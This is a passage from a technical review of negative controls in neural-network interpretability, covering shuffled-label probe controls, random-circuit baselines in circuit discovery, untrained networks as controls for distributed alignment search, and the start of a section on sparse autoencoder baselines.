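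The within-position control matches the suspected error more closely because it preserves the actual relation between position and success. Under this control, position alone appears to get a probe to about 0.55, far below the real scores. All 50 probes scored above the control, although Qwen's probe for a causal judgement task did so by only 0.042 and scored below the origin control.

This control addresses position but not other shortcuts. Shuffling labels across questions also breaks any link between the labels and the question. If some questions are easier and most of their activations recover the answer, a probe could learn to recognise easy questions, and the within-position control would not reveal this. Mehrafarin and Konstas found no significant correlation between a probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy across tasks, which is some reassurance, but the problem could still exist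 within a task. Shuffling labels among activations from the same question would preserve each question's success rate and so test whether the probe relies on question difficulty.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that their study needs no control task. Most of the language models they tested did little better than guessing when asked how often a letter occurs in a word, but linear probes recovered the count from the activations. The probes were trained and tested on different words, so memorising the counts for the training words would not help on the test words. Datta and colleagues add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

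Datta and colleagues are right that the original control task would be uninformative here. With a random label for each word and only new words in the test, every probe would score at chance. But testing on new words does not remove cues that they share with the training words. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detects length could predict the count better than chance. Models also split long words into pieces, and the probe for whole words used the activations at the last piece. If "happiness" and "sadness" both end in the piece "ness", a probe can learn that this piece usually means at least two s's. Datta and colleagues also probed single pieces and used different ones for training and testing, which deals with repeated pieces but not with length.

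Conneau and colleagues measured how strong a shared cue can be. One of their tasks is to identify the tense of a sentence's main verb, with no main verb form shared between the training and test sentences. A classifier that used only which words occur, without any encoder, still scored 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most sentences keep to one tense, so the other verbs usually indicate the main verb's tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. For letter counts, the corresponding check would be to predict the count from the word's length alone.

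### What shuffled labels can catch

Many studies rely on shuffling the probe's labels across all examples and report that accuracy falls to chance. This control reveals excess capacity when accuracy is measured on the examples used for fitting. A linear probe that takes 4,096 activations as input and is fitted on 100 examples can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, so its accuracy on those examples is uninformative.

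If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores above chance on new examples, information about the test labels has leaked into the fitting or selection of the probe. Suppose a researcher probes 32 layers, tests each on 100 examples from two equally common classes and reports the best layer. With shuffled labels, each layer's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. If the layers' accuracies were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 60%. The researcher could detect this inflation by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled labels.

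Shuffling labels does not reveal every leak. If the same sentence is in both the training and test sets, and the shuffle gives the two copies unrelated labels, it removes the leak along with the real signal. Shuffling labels by distinct sentence, so that copies keep the same label, would preserve the leak.

Shuffling the labels also fails to expose a real surface cue, for a similar reason. In a dataset where 90% of short statements are true and 90% of long ones are false, a probe meant to detect truth could score 90% by reading only length. After a full shuffle, length no longer predicts the label and the probe would drop to 50%, but so would a probe that detected truth. In epidemiological terms, the shuffled labels meet the no-effect condition but fail the shared-bias condition, because the shuffle removes the confounder along with the effect. Shuffling only among statements of similar length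 would keep the cue, and the length-reading probe would still score 90%.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) report both a full shuffle of the labels and a check on surface cues. They gave language models a question with five documents and trained linear classifiers on the activations to tell whether the documents contained one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing. This is good evidence against leakage, but it doesn't show which feature of the documents the classifiers detected.

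Their text baselines are more useful for that question. A classifier using only word frequencies in the question and documents scored 0.356, and a separate language model that classifies whether texts agree scored 0.369, so individual words did not reveal the correct label. However, Huq and colleagues created each conflict by pairing a document with a copy in which they had replaced the answer with a different name, and the sets with one answer or none contained no such pair. The classifiers might therefore have detected two nearly identical documents instead of a contradiction, and a word-frequency baseline could easily miss that similarity. A suitable negative control would pair a document with an altered copy that still gives the same answer.

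## Random circuits as controls for circuit discovery, 2023–2026

Circuit discovery changes a network's activations and observes the effect on the output, whereas a probe only reads them. As a negative control, researchers usually compare the circuit they found with randomly chosen parts of the same network, rather than shuffling labels as they do for probes.

### How to score a circuit

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. Later components can take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and researchers treat each connection as an edge in a graph. A circuit is a subset of these edges. GPT-2 small, an old model that many of these studies use, has 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and about 32,000 edges.

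The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary were at home when Mary passed the salt to", the model should continue with "John". Researchers can score a proposed circuit for this task as follows.

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt that has the same form but lacks the relevant names, such as "Alice and Bob were at home when Charlie passed the salt to". Store all the activations.
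2. Run the model on the original prompt, but send the stored activations along every edge outside the circuit. Only the circuit now carries information about John and Mary.
3. Compare the output with the intact model's. One measure is the logit difference, which is how strongly the model prefers "John" to "Mary". Another is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities, which is zero if they are identical.
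4. To test necessity, corrupt the circuit's edges and leave all the others intact. If the model needs the circuit, it should now fail.
5. To test minimality, remove the circuit's edges one at a time. An edge is superfluous if removing it makes no difference.

Some researchers replace the activations with zeros or averages instead, and this choice can change which circuit counts as correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) used Tracr models, tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program. Even in these models, replacing activations with zeros implied a different correct circuit than replacing them with activations from another prompt. Three discovery methods could recover the correct circuit perfectly when they used the matching kind of replacement.

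The necessity test is weak by itself. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the model performed badly after a circuit was removed, regardless of which discovery method had produced the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality.

### Searching a scrambled network

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the model's whole computational graph, works backwards from the output and permanently removes each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

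A search through so many edges might also find a working subgraph by chance. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other methods on "reset networks", made by permuting the weights within each layer's attention matrices and the biases of the MLP layers. Permuting them destroys the network's abilities but preserves properties such as the average size of its activations.

The search still had to match the output of the original, trained network, which makes the reset network a valid negative control. The reset network should contain no circuit for a skill it lacks, whereas a search for the parts that produce its own output could return a correct answer.

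On the induction task (continuing A B … A with B), all three methods came much closer to the trained network's output when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one. However, the two older methods also made progress on the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros. One of them, Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, also made some progress with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

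### Five hypothesis tests

A reset network tests a search method, whereas Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests for individual circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were hard-coded in Tracr models, one for reversing a list and one for computing the proportion of x's in a list. The other four came from trained transformers: induction, IOI, Greater-Than and a "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

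| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of examples | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Binomial |
| Independence | Scores without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's scores | A measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations | The same scores in shuffled order |
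| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges that matter less | Edges from random paths added to the circuit |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than at most 90% of random removals | Share of random removals that do less damage | 100 random circuits |

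A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests if they do not reject the null hypothesis, so too little data would help it pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. A circuit passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if they reject the null hypothesis.

The minimality test includes a negative control. Nobody knows in advance which of a circuit's edges are superfluous, so Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output, assume that it is irrelevant and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. They also correct for testing many edges at once, following the recommendation in the salmon study. This correction makes a circuit more likely to pass, because a false positive in this test is a necessary edge wrongly classified as superfluous.

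The hard-coded circuits serve as positive controls, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing all three of the stricter tests. The equivalence test required no calculation for these circuits because their scores were identical to the models'. None of the other four circuits passed the equivalence test. They outscored the full model on 3% of examples for induction, 7% for Greater-Than, 10% for docstring and 24% for IOI. Of these four, only the induction circuit passed the independence test, and it also passed minimality. IOI and Greater-Than failed minimality, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's without making either less faithful. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, which conflicts with an appendix reporting that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

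The comparisons with random circuits were much more favourable. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random walks between input and output until it had enough edges. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90%.

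The last result is less decisive than it sounds because large circuits have an advantage in this comparison. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given 20-edge circuit 12% of the time, and all of a given 200-edge circuit less than one time in a billion. The IOI circuit has about 1,000 edges, so a random circuit almost always lacks some of them and receives corrupted activations along the missing edges.

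In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed the test. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than corrupting the entire model. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

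The sufficiency test also needs enough random circuits to produce a significant result. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used only ten, with a threshold of 80%. A circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would beat all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so even a perfect result is not significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level would have required at least fourteen random circuits.

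### Seventy-five circuits against 7,500 random ones

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a larger scale, using ACDC on five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and repeated each of these five conditions with three sets of words for each model, which gave 75 circuits. They compared each circuit with 100 sets of the same number of edges, drawn uniformly from the whole graph.

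Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random sets. A circuit that was itself a random draw would do this about once in 101 times, so chance cannot explain why all 75 did. But these random sets are very weak controls, because their edges need not connect. Copying the target requires a chain of at least three edges, from the input to one head, from that head to a second, and from the second head to the output. One circuit in the largest model had 2,097 of 80,581 edges, or 2.6%. A random set of that size contains all three edges of a given chain about once in 57,000 draws.

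A method called EAP-IG scores every edge separately and keeps the top ones, which, like random edges, may not connect. With as many edges as the ACDC circuits had, its edge sets recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. A set that recovers a tenth of a model's accuracy explains the model poorly but might well beat every random set, so a comparison with random sets could fail to expose the problem.

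A random circuit with the same number of edges as a discovered circuit may still differ from it in size when evaluated. Many studies use what Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit scored this way is much larger than its edge count suggests. Random edges are usually spread over more components, so the same number of them could keep even more of the model.

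### A random null that changes its verdict

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used random circuits to judge how stable circuit discovery is. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of defensible settings on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, varying the discovery objective, the replacement activations, the metric and four other choices. A usable circuit resulted from 7,561 of these combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly lies in and how many components it has. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations produce different claims.

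The discovered circuits had a flip rate of 0.73. The two most common claims were that the behaviour was in the early layers (41% of circuits) and that it was in the late layers (28%). Mahale also generated 1,000 collections of random circuits with the same size distribution, and their flip rate was 0.68. At face value, the discovered circuits were less stable than random ones.

The large circuits explain this, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers and so always leads to the same claim.

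| Edges | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the verdict reversed. The flip rate was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones.

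These averages depend heavily on the smallest circuits. Circuits with ten edges make up just over half of the equal-size pairs and account for almost 90% of the flips among discovered circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits are still more stable, but only because they can hardly produce a second claim. A useful null at those sizes would also need to match the number of components in the discovered circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but the problem could arise whenever an analysis pools circuits of different sizes.

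### What random edges leave unmatched

*MechRL* (2026) reflects a common interpretation of this control. If a random subgraph of the same size is unfaithful, the paper attributes the discovered circuit's faithfulness to "these particular edges rather than to retaining enough of them". The control justifies ruling out the number of edges as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that these particular edges are responsible, because a discovered circuit differs from random edges in many other ways.

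The most important difference between a discovered circuit and a random one is that the discovered circuit was selected by a search. If a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits, keeps the one with the best score and compares it with 100 new ones on the same prompts, it will beat all 100 with probability 1,000/1,100, or 91%, even though it is also random. Scoring on new prompts removes the part of this advantage that came from fitting the original prompts, but not the part that came from fitting the replacement activations. Random edges therefore fail the shared-bias condition for errors that the search introduces. Reset networks satisfy it because the same search runs on them with the same freedom.

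Circuits and random edge sets also differ in which layers their edges enter. In GPT-2 small, 36 edges enter the first layer of attention heads and 5,184 enter the twelfth, because later heads receive input from more components. A uniform draw therefore picks edges into the twelfth layer 144 times as often. A circuit that starts by processing names in the early layers will differ from nearly every random set, whichever early heads it uses. Random sets with as many edges into each layer as the circuit has would test whether the choice of heads matters. Matching on connectivity, as Shi and colleagues did with their random walks, removes the advantage a circuit gets from having a path from input to output.

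Matching a control circuit for generic importance is harder. Some components are needed for almost any text, so removing them would ruin performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task too. A circuit that includes them will look necessary even if it has little to do with names. The circuit should be compared with components whose removal does equal damage on unrelated tasks, as some 2026 studies of single components have done.

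*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. In four models, these circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random sets with the same number of edges. This rules out the number of edges as an explanation, but even with a gap this large, the circuits could be more faithful because they contain more edges that are well connected or generally important.

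In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controls by swapping between one and 75% of the edges or heads in published circuits for others. Each edited circuit was the same size as the original, and many kept most of its structure. They then checked whether the more faithful of two circuits, by KL divergence, also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4–8% of pairs on four language-model tasks. The average loss in agreement was only 1 to 4 percentage points, or about one to four of the 100 test prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs on Greater-Than, with an average loss of 26 points.

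The problem was more common among circuits produced by discovery methods, where the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs even without zeros. Some disagreement is unavoidable because KL divergence depends on all the probabilities, while agreement depends only on the top answer. But a score that clearly separates circuits from random edges can still be unreliable for choosing between two good candidates, which is how researchers use it.

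### When several circuits are sufficient

Random circuits are even less informative when a model can perform a task in more than one way. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with the same redundancy as the two-unit network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Its MLP layer returns 1 if either of two heads does. ACDC kept only one of the heads, because it could remove the first one it tested without any effect and then had to keep the other.

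| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | no |

No circuit has all three properties, even though the mechanism is very simple. If the network also had 98 irrelevant heads, A and B would each do better alone than 98% of randomly chosen single heads. Whichever one the researcher found would pass the random control, and the result would give no evidence that the other existed. The control therefore cannot correct for non-identifiability, where the same evidence fits several explanations equally well.

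The same thing seems to happen in real language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates it with a miniature transformer in which several sets of edges are each necessary and sufficient for the output. In the largest Pythia model, pairs of circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from words of similar frequency shared on average only 38% of their combined edges, yet each circuit had outperformed every random circuit it was compared with. Circuits for rare and common words also differed. To test whether these were separate mechanisms, the researchers took the edges common to all conditions and added those found only for one frequency band. The added edges improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band, while random additions of the same size helped very little. The researchers conclude that the circuits are interchangeable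 versions of one mechanism.

Mahale disputes that reading for the IOI circuits, because pairs of them rarely succeeded on the same examples more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about chance for a choice between two names, so many of them are not sufficient circuits. The largest were right about 95% of the time. Two such circuits could share a mechanism and still have a kappa near zero if their few errors came from different replacement activations. The two studies also selected their circuits differently, with Bayat Makou and colleagues tuning one method until its circuits worked and Mahale deliberately varying the settings.

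A more direct way to look for alternatives is to remove the circuit and search again. In the two-head example, this would find B after removing A. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this for GPT-2. After it removed 20 edges from a circuit with 86% faithfulness, no circuit in the rest of the model exceeded 2.4%. This is good evidence against a second circuit that avoids those edges entirely, but there could still be others that share some of them.

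## Untrained networks as controls for causal abstraction, 2023–2026

Comparing a circuit against randomly chosen edges can show that its components matter, but not what they compute. Researchers use causal abstraction to test the stronger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from searches that adjust thousands or millions of numbers until the network and the algorithm match. An untrained network is a natural negative control for these searches because it has learned no algorithm.

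### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a very small algorithm. It takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, copies them into the variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, and answers "true" only if both are true. Their network codes true as 1 and false as 0 and computes

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

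A positive output means "true", and only $p = q = 1$ gives one (0.08).

Suppose a researcher thinks $h_1$ plays the role of $V_1$. An interchange intervention tests this with a base input, say $p = 0, q = 1$, and a source input, say $p = 1, q = 1$.

1. In the algorithm, copying $V_1$ from the source run into the base run makes both variables true, so the answer should be "true".
2. In the network, copying $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

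The prediction fails for this pair but succeeds for the other 15 possible pairs, so the IIA is 94% even though $h_1$ mixes $p$ with $q$. The algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75% without implementing the algorithm.

### Learning a rotation

The two activations in this network are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives coordinates equal to $p$ and $q$, and swapping the first coordinate produces the predicted answer every time.

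Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and assigns each variable $k$ of the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation $R$ to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's prediction. If $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the activations for the base and the source, and $m$ is a list with 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the others, the activations after a swap are

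$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h(b) + m\odot R\,h(s)\big] = h(b) + P\,[h(s) - h(b)],$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The search can therefore choose which directions to copy, but the network's own later layers determine the effect.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a task with four objects, where the network must output whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. In the first layer of a trained network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. A search over groups of unrotated units reached only 60%.

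*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (Weiming Sheng, 2026) reports that when DAS was run on networks with random weights, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near chance in small networks but rose as the hidden layer widened, reaching 0.64 when it was 256 times as wide as the input. One likely reason is that a rotation of $d$ activations has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable angles, which is 120 for 16 units and more than eight million for 4,096. Wide random layers also make more properties decodable, as the fifty random units did in the two-bit network. Although 0.64 is modest, these networks had learned no algorithm for DAS to find, so an IIA from a wide layer should be compared with the IIA from a random network of the same width.

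### A map that stores the answers

Inferring an algorithm from a high IIA, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) does with DAS, depends on limiting the map between activations and coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. In its general form it allows any invertible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes it empty. Under five assumptions, some map gives a network an IIA of 100% for any algorithm that solves the same task:

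- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all texts and all digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Four inputs are enough to show how the proof works.

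1. Choose a map that gives the activations for the four inputs the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. Assign the first coordinate to the variable under test. Copying it from input 4 into input 2 gives (4, 2), a code that belongs to no input.
3. The code (4, 2) identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the algorithm's answer for this swap. Suppose the answer is "true". The map can translate (4, 2) back into any unused activations, so choose some that make the network answer "true".
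4. Do the same for the other eleven mixed codes.

The map now contains a list of the twelve required answers, and the network only outputs them. A different algorithm would need a different list but no change to the network. The argument also works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because such a set leaves uncountably many activations unused.

The theorem's fifth assumption requires the network to give the right answer in runs without a swap. The map and its inverse cancel in those runs, so the map can't help. An untrained network cannot meet this requirement, so the theorem does not apply to it. The evidence that flexible maps find algorithms in untrained networks therefore comes from experiments.

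### Perfect scores in random networks

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with non-linear maps, which they implemented as an invertible neural network of adjustable size. On the equality task, the best non-linear map reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in a network with random weights, even on new examples.

Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which records whether the first or second person named does the giving. With non-linear maps, they found an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before.

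The map needed to reach a high IIA became simpler as the largest model learned. This model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its accuracy on the task. The complexity of the simplest successful map is therefore more informative about training than the IIA of the most powerful one. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and they compare the problem to the unresolved debate about probe capacity.

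In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested with new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. The perfect scores on the random model probably came from the map memorising how that model represents particular names, much as a large probe memorises words.

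Testing on new names may be a better remedy than allowing only rotations, because rotations can miss information that a model stores in another form. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. But they tested on new names in only one task, and a different task might offer other shortcuts.

A map can also exist without being learnable. One of the algorithms for the equality task stores the whole first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted at most 55%, evidently because it was too small to store that many answers.

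### Rotations on a random BERT

Geiger and colleagues had also applied DAS to BERT, but without a random-network check. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. "A man is in a taxi" implies "A man is in a car", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm has one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two differing words. They reported an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm in layer 9, with 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates assigned to each variable.

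Sheng repeated the experiment three times and got 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952. With completely random weights, the IIA was 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 for 64, 128 and 256 coordinates per variable. Sheng also randomised the trained network from the top down, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps:

| Randomised so far | F1 on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
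| and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| and layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| and layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| and layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| and layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Whole network | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The score depends on the trained weights above and below the layer where the swaps are made. Sheng takes the second row as a sign that the causal structure lies in the activations and not in the classifier that reads them. However, the network now does much better after swaps than without them, so the search may have found directions that push a damaged classifier towards the required answers. Sutter and colleagues similarly say that rotations whose IIA exceeds the model's own accuracy may have partly learned the task.

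Sheng's random network most likely scored so much lower than those of Sutter and colleagues because its map was less flexible. A non-linear map can send a mixed code to whatever activations give the right answer. A rotation can only produce $h(b) + P[h(s) - h(b)]$, whether or not those activations give the right answer. The two studies also used different tasks, networks and amounts of data, so the Pythia experiments offer a cleaner comparison. In the same random Pythia models, non-linear maps reached 100% and rotations did not.

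### Whether the random network could have scored high

The random BERT may not meet the shared-bias condition. It seems to have given the same answer to every pair of sentences, since its F1 in the table is 0.333. When two answers are equally common, a network that always gives the same one has an F1 of 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.333.

If so, perhaps no rotation could have changed that answer. The change a swap makes, $P[h(s) - h(b)]$, is never larger than the difference between the activations for two real inputs. If those activations hardly differ, or the later layers hardly respond to the difference, the IIA will stay low no matter how readily the search overfits.

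The scores of 0.36 to 0.39, which Sheng describes as below the chance level of 0.50, are also odd. A constant answer matches half of a balanced set of labels, and a search for higher scores should not do worse than that. Sheng's program may also have calculated an average F1 for the swaps, in which case a constant answer would score about 0.33, and varied but arbitrary answers about 0.50. If so, the network with random weights from layer 8 upwards is a better control than the fully random one, because its score of 0.517 would mean that the swaps changed the answer, but not as the algorithm predicts.

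A researcher can easily count how often swaps change the random network's answer at all, and can shift the classifier's threshold so that the network gives each answer half the time. If IIA is still low after that, the result is much better evidence that DAS doesn't overfit.

Trained networks whose answers do vary give better evidence that rotations can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit in two versions of a model that does addition, using a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. On new problems the IIA was 1.6% for one version and 12.5% for the other. Each swap should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would score zero, whereas a constant answer scores 75% in the two-variable example. The result shows that DAS does not always find a good alignment,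 though the model may still represent the carry in a form that this search missed.

### Wrong algorithms that solve the task

Sheng's last test kept the trained BERT and changed the algorithm. The IIA was 0.507 with shuffled counterfactual labels (the answers the algorithm predicts after each swap) and 0.503 with two random yes-or-no variables in place of negation and word relation. The trained network's answers vary, so this control avoids the problem of a constant output. But accuracy on new examples should be at chance anyway, as with shuffled probe labels. The training loss is more informative. It fell to 77 for the proposed algorithm but only to 680 and 2,372 for the two wrong ones, so the rotation could not memorise arbitrary answers.

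Sheng acknowledges that both algorithms were obviously wrong. A plausible wrong algorithm would give the right answer on every ordinary input and differ from the true one only in its predictions after a swap. Using one as a control would test whether IIA can identify the algorithm a network uses or only shows that the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues ran such a test in a small network. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each say whether a pair of objects is equal. The expressions $(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c)$ and $b \wedge (a \vee c)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or", always have the same value. But an algorithm for the first stores $a \wedge b$ and $b \wedge c$, while an algorithm for the second stores $b$ and $a \vee c$. The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm and searched both networks for both. These are the approximate scores from the second layer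 on:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA, algorithm used | IIA, other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c)$ | Rotation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| $b \wedge (a \vee c)$ | Rotation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Either | Non-linear | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm, but non-linear maps could not. Even with a rotation, the wrong algorithm scored up to 0.75, so a score at that level does not mean that a network implements three quarters of an algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs so that swaps within a group succeed in both directions. This could show whether the successes behind such a score come mainly from inputs where the two algorithms make the same predictions.

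Researchers usually don't know the true algorithm in larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on whether a price lay between two bounds, and compared four algorithms that all solve the task. The two that check the price against one or both bounds had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at or above the model's task accuracy of 0.85. The two that use the midpoint or treat the bounds as a single unit peaked at about 0.72. Random rotations, the baseline, scored about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second, so the first pair beat the baseline by roughly 0.35 and the second by roughly 0.12. This is good evidence for the first pair over the second, but it doesn't rule out an untested algorithm.

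In the BERT experiment, Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of one of the two words and works out their relation later. On the swaps used for training, it had an IIA of 0.96 in layer 9, close to the 1.00 for the algorithm that stores the relation itself. They then split the coordinates found for the relation and saw that these consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. They concluded that BERT had stored the words and not the relation. Neither random weights nor shuffled labels would have revealed this. Researchers could measure how often DAS makes this kind of mistake by training a BERT to use one known algorithm and then searching it for another that gives the same answers.

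## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026

Unlike causal abstraction, training a sparse autoencoder doesn't start with a hypothesis about the network. It produces tens of thousands of features, and the researcher then has to judge whether they are real. Two kinds of random baseline help with this judgement. One runs the autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. The other keeps the trained transformer and fixes part of the autoencoder at random values.

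### From activations to a score

For a list of activations $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c,$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

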